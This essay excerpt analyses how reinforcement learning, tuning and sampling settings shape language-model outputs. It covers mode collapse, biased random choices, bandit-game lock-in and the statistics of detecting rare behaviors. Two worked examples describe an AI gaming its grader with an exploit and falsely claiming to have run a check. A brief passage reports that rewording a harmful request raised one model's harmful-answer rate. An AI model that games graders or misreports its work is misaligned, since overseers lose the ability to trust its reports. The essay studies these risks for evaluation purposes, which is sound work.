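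Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best.

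*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic problems, so familiar test problems cannot be the whole explanation. The study compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after some more specialized training. Both versions learned from the same stored answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. The effect of the random rewards therefore depended on what the model had already learned.

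Individual runs varied widely. With answers from the earlier version, the later one improved from 13.5% to 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. One would expect such a spread from drift without a consistent direction, and it makes the best run weak evidence of the typical effect.

Random rewards do not always strengthen a habit. On logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards made a Qwen model write less code, while random rewards had no significant effect. But Shao and colleagues' result still shows that a behavior can become more common during training without earning more reward than its alternatives. If an off-target behavior becomes more common, developers cannot conclude from that alone that the grader rewards it more than the alternatives.

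### When a mixture can last

Two behaviors can coexist indefinitely if the reward for each depends on how common it is. Let q be B's share, and let R_A and R_B be the average rewards at that share. As before, a mixture under REINFORCE stops changing where the two rewards are equal. For the mixture to be stable, R_B − R_A must fall as q rises. B then receives less reward than A when its share is slightly too high, which lowers the share, and more when its share is slightly too low, which raises it. Interval schedules meet this condition because rewards build up at an option while the learner isn't choosing it. A grader with fixed error rates does not, because R_B − R_A is the same at every share.

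Suppose right answers pass 70% of the time. An exploit passes 90% of the time while it is rare, but reviewers recognize it more easily as it spreads, so its chance of passing is 0.9 − 0.8q, where q is the exploit's share of answers. The two pass equally often when q = 0.25, and the policy settles at 75% right answers and 25% exploits. The exploit then accounts for 25% of the rewards, as the matching law requires. Its share depends on how quickly its pass rate falls as it spreads, so the share can't be predicted from the 90% rate alone. If the reviewers respond late, the share may also swing above and below 25%.

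Several methods from earlier sections deliberately create the same condition. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus subtracts more from an answer's reward as that answer becomes more likely. Dividing each reward by the answer's probability has a stronger effect and makes a 70/30 split stable when the payoffs are 0.7 and 0.3.

Some graders do the reverse. When developers have no answer key, they may reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes this with groups of three rollouts. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a rollout with the first answer agrees with the majority 84% of the time and a rollout with the second 64% of the time. The gap widens as the first answer becomes more common, so an even split is unstable and the model moves toward a single answer on each problem. With many training problems,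 shared weights can also pull the model toward giving the same answer to all of them. Ding reproduced this in simulations and in a small language model, where removing the shared direction in the weights prevented it.

None of the training experiments described here used a grader that became stricter as an exploit spread. Developers do something similar when they find a loophole and close it, but a complete fix reduces the exploit's reward to zero no matter how often the policy uses it, which removes the conditions for a lasting mixture.

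## Chat models asked questions with many good answers

Many requests to a chat model have no single correct answer. A metaphor for time could involve a river or a thief, and raters might like both equally well. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect training to narrow such choices, but did not show by how much. Researchers measure the narrowing by sending a model the same request many times and comparing the answers.

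### Early reports and a correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, describes an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that gave almost the same answer every time to odd questions such as "are bugs real?" The model often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. The *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, spread its choices fairly evenly but slightly favored 42.

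Janus originally blamed RLHF, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and in early experiments it showed more collapse than an RLHF model did. Training on such samples is a form of *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Human ratings still determined which examples the model learned from, so the correction weakens the case against RLHF as an algorithm more than the case against training on people's preferences.

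In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. To compare the two methods, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature one. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised ones. A third measure, based on how often the outputs contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. They also found no difference in initial tests on general instructions, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

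They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which made the summaries worse and less varied. The penalty should have kept the RLHF model closer to the supervised model, which was more varied. The formula for the optimal policy gives no reason to expect the drop in variety, so these runs may have ended far from the optimum.

### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They sent each model 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated the similarity between embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71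 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that figure just as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers to make a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it, because the models also repeat ideas.

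Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. In 2,150 answers from the older models, it was 90.2%. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older models' answers, so the pattern is closer to one dominant idea and many rare ones than to the two visible groups Jiang and colleagues had described, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

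Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across all 12, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify, so the models' answers usually vary more than the river example suggests.

Neither study shows that the models' answers vary less than people's, and people also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

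Tuning can also make a model's answers more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, and a developer who checks only wording and quality can miss the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On story-writing prompts, tuning the reasoning version raised a measure of varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80 and lowered a measure of varied meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

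### Choosing at random on request

A model that can generate many good answers may still be unable to generate them equally often. A model simulating a fair coin with a one-token answer, for example, has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probability.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four tuned versions of it, each with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with 7 slightly ahead. Every tuned model favored 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own tuned version, Llama-Instruct, answered 7 most of the time.

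When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, the overall frequencies became more even, but the tuned models avoided repeating numbers. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which occurs in only about one in 650 truly random sequences. The base models' most common result was three repeats, the same as for truly random draws.

The same weakness makes a model do worse in games that reward unpredictability. In 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, West and Potts let the opponent see the model's probabilities before each move. They used a similar opponent for hide and seek, in which the model chose a hiding place each round. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models. The three Tulu rows are successive stages of one training recipe.

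| Policy | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly random choice | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO added | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, reinforcement learning added | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Most of the decline in the Tulu models came before the final reinforcement learning stage.

Newer models have similar problems, and the answer a model favors can change with the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on random-choice tasks, running each task 50 times with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 answered "heads" 84% of the time in English but 54% in Chinese, which is consistent with a fair coin over 50 flips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" in English, Chinese and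 Spanish, but usually "heads" in French.

When asked for an integer between −10 and 10, Claude gave the same one every time, while most of the other models favored 3, 7 and their negatives. The models did better with four-digit PINs, which most of them rarely repeated. But 50 draws are too few to tell whether a model would cover all 10,000 possible PINs evenly.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) extended such tests to 15 probability distributions and found that 11 leading models struggled to sample from them. Turning on reasoning may not solve the problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the models' written reasoning showed a good understanding of the target distribution, but their samples did not follow it.

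These tests start a new conversation for every draw. When models can see their earlier choices, most can come close to an even split by alternating, as an earlier section described. Without that history, an even split requires the right probabilities on each separate draw. (A model that can run code can avoid the problem by calling a random-number generator.)

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

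Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of answers from three versions of Olmo 3 after each stage of training. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR, while the third went through RLVR alone. The table shows each change in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety remaining |
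|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RLVR only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before answering, was trained on examples written by only two other models. Supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model but used examples from more sources, and it recovered about 40% of the lost variety. The data therefore seem to matter as much as the method. The RLVR-only result does not show what RLHF would do to a base model, because a reward model can give higher scores to one style of answer, while a checker accepts any correct answer.

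This may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning so much less narrow than RLHF. Their supervised model learned from summaries written by people, which probably varied more than answers from two language models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward collapse. Depending on the model and the data, the result can be less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning can bring it closer in either case.

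As in the earlier RLVR experiments, some of the measured loss comes from dropping wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

### A preference for familiar text

Another possible cause is that raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They use an answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write its reward as

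r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If two answers are equally good, the second factor cancels and the optimal policy raises their odds under the reference policy to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the reference policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, and β = 0.1. With no typicality bias (α = 0), the split stays at 70/30. It becomes 84/16 if α = 0.1 and 99.4/0.6 if α = 0.5. A small preference for familiar text can nearly eliminate an equally good but less common answer.

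To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. These values can't be used directly in the formula because they depend on the rating scale and on average log probability per token. Answers that are equally correct can also differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the effect could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

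A small poetry contest run by West and Potts supports the same conclusion. People compared four-line poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its tuned versions. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original. But people tended to prefer the pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), and originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). Training on such preferences would do little to reward originality.

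Typicality bias could explain why tuned Llama models favor 7, which was already the base model's most common choice. If a base model chose 7 in 15% of samples and each of the other ten numbers in 8.5%, raising the probabilities to the sixth power would increase 7's share to 75%. But this kind of sharpening never changes the order of equally good answers, so it does not explain why text-davinci-002 favored 97 when its base model favored 42, or why Janus found almost no relation between the two models' rankings of the other numbers. Typicality bias is probably one cause among several.

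### Temperature, cutoffs and chat formatting

Sampling settings can also shrink the share of less likely answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the probability, and Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. But West and Potts sampled game moves at temperature one with no cutoff, and the tuned models were still more predictable than the base models.

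If training had only sharpened the probabilities, a higher temperature should largely undo the sharpening. When Janus raised the temperature to 1.4, text-davinci-002's answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. West and Potts also found that the bias in random numbers remained after they adjusted for temperature.

Chat software adds markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers also substantially restrict the range of answers, even at high sampling temperatures.

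### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list.

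Across poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. It recovered about 67% of the base model's variety, and more capable models tended to benefit more. Users can also adjust the method, for example by asking only for answers with a probability below 10%.

Verbalized sampling may work just as well without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers in one list. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o scored 93% for coverage with the plain list and 87% when the prompt also requested probabilities. For Llama 8B, the scores were 92% and 94%. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so the tendency to avoid repeats that makes it a poor random-number generator helps it give different answers.

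Rewording a request for a single answer also helps, but less clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. Many more answers to the reworded requests were too hard to classify, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

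Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot fix the loss of variety on their own. They base this on finding that turning off the Think model's reasoning did not make its final answers more varied. This shows that the reasoning format did not cause the loss, but they did not test asking the model for several answers.

The best evidence that the weights retain the missing alternatives comes from a test in which models named US states. When asked for one state at a time, they repeatedly named the same few, such as California and Texas. Zhang and colleagues also asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities and averaged the results of ten attempts. These probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of only 0.12. The model could still produce the rarer states and estimate how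 common they were, though it seldom chose them when asked for one.

How often a model gives an answer under one prompt can be a poor predictor of how often it gives that answer under another. Suppose a model gives its fifth most likely answer 1% of the time when a user asks for one answer. If it lists its top five when a user asks for five different answers, that answer will appear every time.

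## Chat models choosing repeatedly between uncertain payoffs

Researchers can also give a chat model a problem like the 70/30 example. A program tells the model that it has two options with unknown payoffs and asks it to pick one. The program then draws a reward, adds the choice and its outcome to the prompt, and asks again, often for 50 or 100 rounds. Computer scientists call this a *bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

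The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so the test measures learning within a conversation, not how training divided the model's behavior among options. A model that training has narrowed to one answer may still change it after reading that it failed ten times, and a model that settles on one option during a game does so without receiving any training reward for it.

### Two planets

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a game in which a space explorer visits Planet X or Planet Y and finds either 100 gold coins or nothing. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Each condition consisted of 200 games of 100 rounds. The four sampling settings ranged from strict (temperature zero, with a cutoff that kept only the most likely tokens) to exploratory (temperature two, with no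 cutoff).

In one condition, both planets paid 25% of the time, so every way of dividing the visits earned the same on average. The models almost always visited X first. With a temperature of one and the same cutoff as the strict setting, DeepSeek's visits averaged 50/50 over all games, but the standard deviation between games was 0.45. The maximum is 0.50, which would require every game to stay on one planet, so about half the games must have stayed mostly on X and half mostly on Y. People in a 2019 experiment also averaged close to 50/50, but with a standard deviation of only 0.18, so most of them divided their choices.

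The table shows the results at the strict setting, including those from a second condition in which X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%.

| Model | Equal payoffs: games with at least 80% of visits to one planet | Unequal payoffs: share of visits to X | Unequal payoffs: switches after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 95% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 96% | 10% |

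When two planets have equal payoffs, early luck probably determines which one a model settles on. If X gives a reward in the first few rounds, the model stays there. If X fails, the model may try Y, and a reward there keeps it on Y. This is lock-in, although it doesn't lower the model's expected reward when the payoffs are equal.

With unequal payoffs, the models did not match probabilities, which would have meant visiting X 75% of the time. Gemini averaged 74.2 rewards per game, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. However, X was always the better planet, and the models also tended to visit it first. A model that ignored the outcomes and always answered X would have made the better choice every time, so this condition cannot show how much the models learned.

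Raising the temperature made the models switch more often, sometimes without good reason. At the exploratory setting, when X was the better planet, Gemini visited it only 65% of the time. The model switched after 32% of its rewards as well as 51% of its failures, which suggests noise in the sampling rather than a weak form of matching.

The researchers explain the lock-in with the same softmax formula as in the one-logit example, setting the log odds of visiting X to τ(V_X − V_Y), where V_X and V_Y are the learned values of the planets and a larger τ makes choices more predictable. They capped τ at 5, and the estimate reached the cap in nearly every condition. They interpret this as almost deterministic choice based on slowly learned values. But if a reward counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time has a value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet's value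 is zero, the formula with τ = 5 predicts only 78% of visits to the first, too few to explain why DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of failures. A tendency to repeat whatever appears in the record, like the one Kwon and colleagues found, may account for some of the difference. The researchers suggest adding such a tendency to the formula in future work.

### Giving up on the better option

Lock-in reduces a model's reward when it settles on the worse option. A *greedy* learner, which always chooses the option with the best average reward so far, can do this after two rounds. If it tries each option in the 70/30 example once, there is a 9% chance that A gives no reward and B does. A's average is then zero and B's stays above zero, so the learner never tries A again.

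In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose repeatedly among five buttons, one that paid 60% of the time and four that each paid 40% of the time. In more than 60% of 20 games, each 500 rounds long, GPT-4 with a basic prompt never chose the best button again after the early rounds. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed because they kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, the only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward, and room to reason before answering.

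Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of poor choices in Gemma 2 models. With ten options and 50 rounds, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of the options when they could reason, then mostly kept to the best one they had found. Without reasoning, models of every size tried only about 25%. When one action appeared many times in the history, the 2-billion-parameter model chose it 96% of the time, even if that action had earned little. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

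The largest model usually calculated correctly which option to try but often didn't choose it, so lack of knowledge was not its main obstacle. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a standard method that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with larger bonuses for options tried less often. The model did the calculation correctly 87% of the time. When its calculation was correct, it chose the best option it had already tried 58% of the time and the option its calculation favored only 21% of the time.

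### Training models to explore

Reinforcement learning on many bandit problems can change how a model learns within a conversation. After 30,000 updates, Schmied and colleagues' smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the options than before, although it still explored less than it should. Adding a point of reward during training each time it tried a new option raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every option once at the start helped most and brought the largest one close to UCB's performance, which shows that it could use the evidence well once it had it.

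Better average results can hide a higher risk of lock-in. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems with five options, then tested it in 64 games of 300 rounds.

| Policy | Choices of the best option | Games that never returned to it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before training | 63% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards | 80% | 4.7% |
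| Supervised training on examples of UCB | 81% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning to copy UCB's choices | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 72% | 25% |

The untrained model kept exploring, while the trained ones usually settled on the best option but sometimes abandoned it. The highest figure for a trained model, 9.4%, is only six games, so the ranking of the training methods is uncertain. Chen and colleagues did find a plausible mechanism in the reasoning of the model that learned to copy UCB's choices. UCB scores each option as

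average reward + C × √(log t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has chosen that option, and C is a constant. While an option goes unchosen, t keeps growing and n does not, so the bonus rises until UCB tries the option again. The trained model usually wrote log(n + 1) in place of log t. The bonus for a neglected option then stays the same, and one run of bad luck can end the model's interest in it permanently.

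### Comparisons with people

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people per task on three established psychological tests. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks over 80 rounds. Two decks offer large immediate gains but larger penalties, and the other two pay less at first but more in the long run. All five models outscored the people, and most came close to UCB.

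The two good decks had equal average returns. In the last ten rounds, people chose them about equally often, whereas every model favored one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the other. The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur, but that alone would not explain why the models preferred different decks. These results are totals over all players, so they do not show whether each person or each model run used both decks.

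Another task closely resembles the 70/30 prediction experiments. Players saw ten boxes, for example seven red and three blue, and bet on the color of the box that hid a coin. With the odds visible, the models maximized instead of matching, choosing the more common color almost every time at every ratio. People did so less consistently, especially at 6:4.

In the third task, a hidden rule for sorting cards changed without notice. Four of the five models got more cards right than people did, but most of their errors came from continuing to use the old rule, whereas people made more errors of other kinds.

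In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ten-round games with two options. When GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 answered without reasoning, they chose more randomly than people and had less tendency to repeat their last choice. Reasoning generally made them less random and more likely to try options they knew little about. In a 300-round game with four options whose payoffs drifted, even the reasoning models tried little-known options too rarely.

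The results may differ from those of the planet game partly because of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues used numerical scores that varied around an average, so each result gave more information than a success or failure would. The models and prompts also differed, so the cause is hard to isolate.

### Labels, order and familiar tasks

The names of the options can matter more than their payoffs. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. It measured lost reward on a scale from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its score rose to 0.79, even though the payoffs never varied and the prompt showed the average for each option tried. In a version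 about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 32B chose the worst option every time, for a score of 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was harder to mislead, but its score still reached 0.56 in one version.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, which left the differences between the options unchanged. This would not have changed the average REINFORCE update, but the chat models explored much more when all the rewards were negative, and misleading names had less effect.

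Recent models still tend to choose the option listed first. *Do Language Models Mix?* included a one-round game whose two actions had mirror-image payoffs. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the action listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. The experiment varied the order, so each action still received about half the choices overall. This result shows why bandit experiments need to vary which option comes first, although the game was not a learning task.

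*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It reports that Qwen3-4B chose the best slot machine 89.2% of the time, while three other small models did so 25% to 38% of the time. In the version with two machines, the better one was always number 2, so a preference for that number would look like learning. The reported rewards are also impossible. Qwen3-4B is reported to have won 11,150 tokens in 12,500 choices, but a machine that pays 65% of the time would produce only about 8,125. Because 11,150 is exactly 89.2% of 12,500, it probably counts choices of the best machine. These results are weak evidence for any of the three outcomes.

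Familiarity with the tasks is harder to rule out, since the models' training data probably covered bandits and the Iowa Gambling Task. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs to reduce this effect. They also tried different temperatures and story settings with GPT-4o and found similar patterns, but did not repeat those checks on the other four models.

### Newer models on larger searches

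There appears to be no plain two-option test of the strongest models from late 2026. The closest experiment is in *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), where models had 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000 simulated proteins. They could use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest an old one. Unlike in a bandit task, the score depended only on the candidate the model picked at the end.

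Current models differ in how much they repeat or explore. On the main version of the task, repeats made up 75% of Opus 4.7's measurements, 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, and 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For two older models, the share was more than 90%. Two simple scripted strategies had shares of 24% and 38%, and both made better final picks than any of the models.

Some apparent lock-in may also come from difficulty thinking of alternatives rather than a preference for the known candidate. Most new candidates that the models proposed did not work at all, and the program rejected them. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, the three models that had repeated most repeated known candidates less often. This difficulty cannot arise when the prompt names both options.

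JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found that leading models explored too little on three other interactive tasks. Splitting the same number of attempts across several independent runs improved the results, although their theory predicted no gain. One possible reason is that separate runs commit early to different options.

### The missing test on interval schedules

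None of these experiments used an interval schedule, the condition under which animals match, and no one appears to have published such a test on a language model. The payoffs in Zhang and colleagues' four-option game drifted, but they changed at random and did not build up while an option went unchosen.

The interval version of the 70/30 example would make a useful test. Over 100 rounds, the best cycle, four choices of A and then one of B, earns only about seven more rewards than always choosing A, so the share of choices going to each option would be more informative than the score. Researchers could also run the same model on the ratio version, with neutral labels and the better option in a random position. A model that responds to the returns should choose B more often on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule. A model that mainly repeats the choices it sees in the record should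 keep choosing one option on both schedules.

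## Predicting rare off-target behavior

Suppose B is an off-target behavior, such as claiming to have run a check that the model never ran. Training rewards B 30% of the time and the honest alternative, A, 70% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model did B in 1% of its answers. A developer who knows these figures could still predict very different rates of B after training, depending on how they think the model learns.

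| Assumption | B's predicted rate | Cases per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | 30% | 300,000 |
| Fixed exploration, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Unfinished decline, 10,000 REINFORCE updates with η = 0.1 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.018% | 185 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.04 | 0.00005% | 0.5 |
| Matching law (always A) | 0% | 0 |

Even without the last row, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 600,000. The earlier sections gave little reason to expect a language model to show the top two rates, but the unfinished decline still leaves about 4,000 times as many cases as the optimum at β = 0.04.

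B's reward rate is also a poor guide to how often B will appear unless A's rate is known too. If the grader rewarded B 80% of the time and still rewarded A 70% of the time, B would appear in 11% of answers at the optimum for β = 0.04, instead of in about one in two million.

Comparing saved copies of the model from different points in training can help distinguish these explanations. On the average path, another 10,000 updates would reduce a 0.2% rate that is still falling to about 0.11%, whereas the rate would stay at 0.2% if the policy were already at its optimum. However, the developer has to measure rates that may be too low to show up in ordinary tests.

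### How much a clean test can rule out

If B has probability p in each test, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. After 1,000 tests with no cases, the bound is about 0.3%, so the results are compatible with up to about 3,000 cases in a million uses. OpenAI similarly states that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 100,000 conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests with no cases.

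In the example, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal B if its rate were 30% or 5%. At 0.2%, they would miss it 14% of the time. At 0.018%, even 10,000 tests would miss it 16% of the time. The rate also remains uncertain when tests find only a few cases, since 10 cases in 1,000 tests are compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Grading errors matter more as the behavior gets rarer. If the grader misses half of the real cases, the upper bound doubles. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 answers per million even when B never happens.

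### When the risk sits in a few prompts

How much a clean test can show also depends on whether an average rate of 1% is spread evenly over all prompts or comes from a few of them.

Suppose a developer runs ten prompts 100 times each and never sees B. If every prompt had a 1% chance of producing B, this result would occur only 0.004% of the time. If one prompt in a hundred always produced B and the rest never did, it would occur 90% of the time, because a sample of ten prompts would usually miss the bad ones. With only ten prompts sampled, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that always produce B is 26%. Running 1,000 different prompts once each without seeing B would lower the bound on the average rate to 0.3% in either case, but would not show how the risk was spread across prompts.

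Small changes in wording can move a prompt from one group to the other. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. They estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in eight million to 28% when the question asked for the "leading method" instead of the "best way". The 28% is the highest of 25 results, so it doesn't measure the typical effect of rewording.

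### Temperature

Halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens. If a single token decides between A and B, and B has a 1% chance at temperature one, halving the temperature changes B's odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,801, or about a 0.01% chance. A developer who tested at temperature one-half would see B about a hundred times less often than customers using temperature one. At temperature two, B would appear about 9% of the time.

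A lower temperature can also make B more common. Suppose B always begins with the same token, which has a 1% chance, while A's answers begin with any of 990 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance. B's first token is then the most likely one, and halving the temperature raises B's share from 1% to about 9%. Tests therefore need to use the same sampling settings as the product.

Testing one answer per request at temperature zero can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, taking one answer per request at temperature zero and then 10,000 per request at temperature one. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

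Part of this increase could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A deployed model may receive far more queries than its developer can test. Jones and colleagues start from each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's answer shows a given behavior. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the highest p will be roughly the value that one query in 100,000 reaches, and a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include a query with a p that high.

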